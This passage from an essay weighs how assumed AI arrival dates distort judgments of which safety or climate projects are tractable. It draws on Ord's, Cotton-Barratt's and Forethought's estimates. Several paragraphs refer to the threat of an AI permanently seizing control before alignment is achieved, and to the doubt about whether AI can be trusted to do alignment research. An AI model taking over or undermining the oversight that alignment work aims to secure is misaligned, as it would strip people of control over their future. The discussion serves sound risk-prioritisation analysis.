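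Ord gives two examples of slow projects from his own career. He and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought advanced AI might come too soon for a book to matter. It came out in time, and many people who work on these risks have told him that it inspired them. Ord chose to mention these successes, so they show that slow projects can have very large effects, but not how often they do.

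The 80% figure also depends on Ord's forecast. Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 median of 2030, a five-year project that starts today would have less than an even chance of finishing in time. Ord adds that AI safety work may be more valuable now than later because few people are doing it, which favours quick projects. After allowing for all this, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

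An unfinished project may still have value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems able to do research could take over incomplete work, and that people's early progress would help steer the systems towards that work. If the half-finished project kept a quarter of its value, it would be worth 25 units even if the deadline were certain to arrive in four years. This assumes that the AI can be trusted to do the research, which is a big assumption when the research is about how to make AI trustworthy.

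### When the assumed date is too far away

Assuming a distant date causes the opposite error. Suppose an emergency plan is worth 100 units if transformative AI arrives within five years, and nothing if it arrives later. Someone who assumes it will arrive in 2050 values the plan at zero. Using Ord's one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years, the plan's expected value is 20 units. If the plan costs a tenth as much as the five-year project, it is expected to do two and a half times as much good per dollar.

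In a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord used a survey in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. He took this to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He wrote that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, because researchers might pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or work for years on something that later tools would make easy. He thought that recruiting people and setting priorities could be worth ten times as much if done early.

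That advice is sound if the risk is certain to be decades away. But Ord added a note to the essay after Cotton-Barratt pointed out that AI might come sooner than expected, in which case only the early researchers could have helped.

Cotton-Barratt tried to measure the size of this effect by asking colleagues to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives the value of extra work on the early scenario compared with the later one:

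0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Work on the less likely, earlier scenario was therefore estimated to be about three times as valuable as work on the later one. This estimate is fragile, since the lowest answers to all three questions would give a ratio of 0.12 and the highest 153. In Cotton-Barratt's other model, where early work makes the field grow, work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. We can't tell from these estimates which scenario deserved more work, but they show that an unlikely early date could matter as much as a likely later one.

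Fear of looking foolish can push people towards either error. Cotton-Barratt expected it to discourage people from preparing for AI to arrive early, because 20 years of preparation would probably look like a waste afterwards. Ord now sees it discouraging slow projects, because people imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of their work obsolete. In both cases, doing the work can be the right decision even if the work ends up wasted.

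### The 1.5°C limit as a cliff and as a benchmark

The same calculation applies to climate change. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the world's effort to cut emissions would lower peak warming by 0.1°C. The table shows the share of total damage this would prevent under two of the damage curves compared earlier, the step at 1.5°C and the quadratic.

| Peak warming without the extra effort | Damage comes in a step at 1.5°C | Damage grows with the square of warming |
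|---|---|---|
| 1.45°C | No damage to prevent | 13.3% |
| 1.55°C | 100% | 12.5% |
| 1.65°C | 0% | 11.8% |

If 1.5°C is a cliff, doubling effort is unnecessary if projected warming is 1.45°C, solves the whole problem at 1.55°C and achieves nothing at 1.65°C. If 1.5°C is a benchmark on a slope, tractability is almost the same at all three temperatures. It falls slightly as projected warming rises because the total damage is larger, even though the doubling prevents more damage.

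The world is about to pass 1.5°C. Anyone who believes that emissions cuts achieve nothing past that point would soon put their tractability at zero, even though each tonne avoided would still prevent as much warming as before.

### What a deadline clarifies

Deadlines help people work out when to start. Ord's 2014 essay compares some research to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. If a research programme has five stages that take a year each, it needs five years however many people join. With four years left, its managers have to drop a stage or start one before they know the results of the previous one. An estimate of progress per doubling would leave this out, because it measures the amount of work and not the order.

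A deadline also helps people decide which tasks to do first. Ord recommends starting early on choosing a direction, learning skills and recruiting, since their benefits accumulate, and leaving most specialist work until people understand the threat better. In the 2014 essay he suggests that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. Those hours only help if they come before the danger does, so the best time to switch from recruiting to research depends on the deadline.

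Work that takes years to produce results can be impractical under an early deadline but worthwhile under a later one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that detailed plans based on existing safety techniques are most valuable if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027. Outreach to students, or support for candidates in state elections who may later reach national office, has more time to produce results if full automation comes in 2035 or 2045.

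Some tasks are useful only before an event. In the 2026 interview, Ord calls transformative AI the "deadline for alignment", because people need to have aligned an AI before it is able to take over. People can plan for such an event without knowing its date. In Ord's volcano comparison, a town faces an eruption that may come within one year or after ten. The town needs an evacuation plan immediately, since it could not build defences within a year, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case it has longer.

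### What a deadline distorts

A deadline distorts estimates of tractability most directly by encouraging all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a safety programme would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 15%. Someone who asks only whether it will solve alignment by 2030 would answer no and give it no credit, even though it solves a quarter of the problem by 80,000 Hours' method.

A close deadline makes slow work look less useful, because its benefits are the most likely to arrive too late. Ord thinks the people already working on AI risk underrate projects that take five years or more, such as founding new research fields, negotiating treaties and designing institutions for a world with little work left for humans. He suggests that different people should prepare for different dates, instead of everyone preparing for all of them.

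Slow work such as adaptation can look useless if people expect all the harm to arrive when a threshold is crossed. Before the crossing, the plan is to avoid the harm, and afterwards the harm has supposedly already happened. If harm instead increases gradually, a sea wall or a better defence against cyberattacks reduces the damage at any level of warming or AI capability, including levels that people had hoped to avoid.

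Finally, a deadline can make people give up too soon. Ord describes people who think for less than a day about how to verify an AI treaty, decide that it is probably impossible and conclude that "I guess we will all die". He contrasts this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were destroying bombers. Eventually someone suggested sawing the bombers in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for spy planes to see. Ord doesn't show that a date caused the despair he describes, but people who are certain that only a year remains have little reason to look for a solution that may take several years to find.

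### When the outcome really is all-or-nothing

Some AI outcomes may be abrupt and irreversible. If an AI took permanent control, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, later work on alignment would achieve nothing. A model in which damage rises gradually would then understate both the loss and the importance of acting before the takeover.

Even so, a partial increase in early effort would still improve the chance of success. The fusion example also had a step, at the amount of spending that solves the problem. Because nobody knew where the step was, each doubling of spending added the same ten percentage points to the chance of success. If the difficulty of controlling AI is just as uncertain, early work has a good chance of deciding whether the problem is solved, although nobody will be able to tell in advance.

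This argument fails if people know that success requires a large minimum effort. A commenter on Kwa's post gives the example of COVID vaccines. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made no appreciable difference, because neither sum could pay for delivering vaccines to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped substantially. If preventing an AI takeover similarly needs a treaty that every major power joins, then a doubling that brings in two countries instead of one may achieve very little unless those countries persuade others.

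Even when one part of a problem has a sharp threshold, work on another part can still bring gradual gains. Forethought's note on short timelines separates the chance of avoiding an AI takeover from how good the future would be without one. If the chance is 80% and the future without a takeover would achieve 50 out of 100 possible units of value, the expected value is 40 units. Raising the chance to 90% would add 5 units. Improving the future from 50 to 60, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, would add 8.

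The value of preventing a takeover may also depend on when companies fully automate AI research. Forethought estimates, with low confidence, that a future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% better if they did so by 2035 than if they did so by 2027, mainly because a rapid change in 2027 would carry a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the earlier one.
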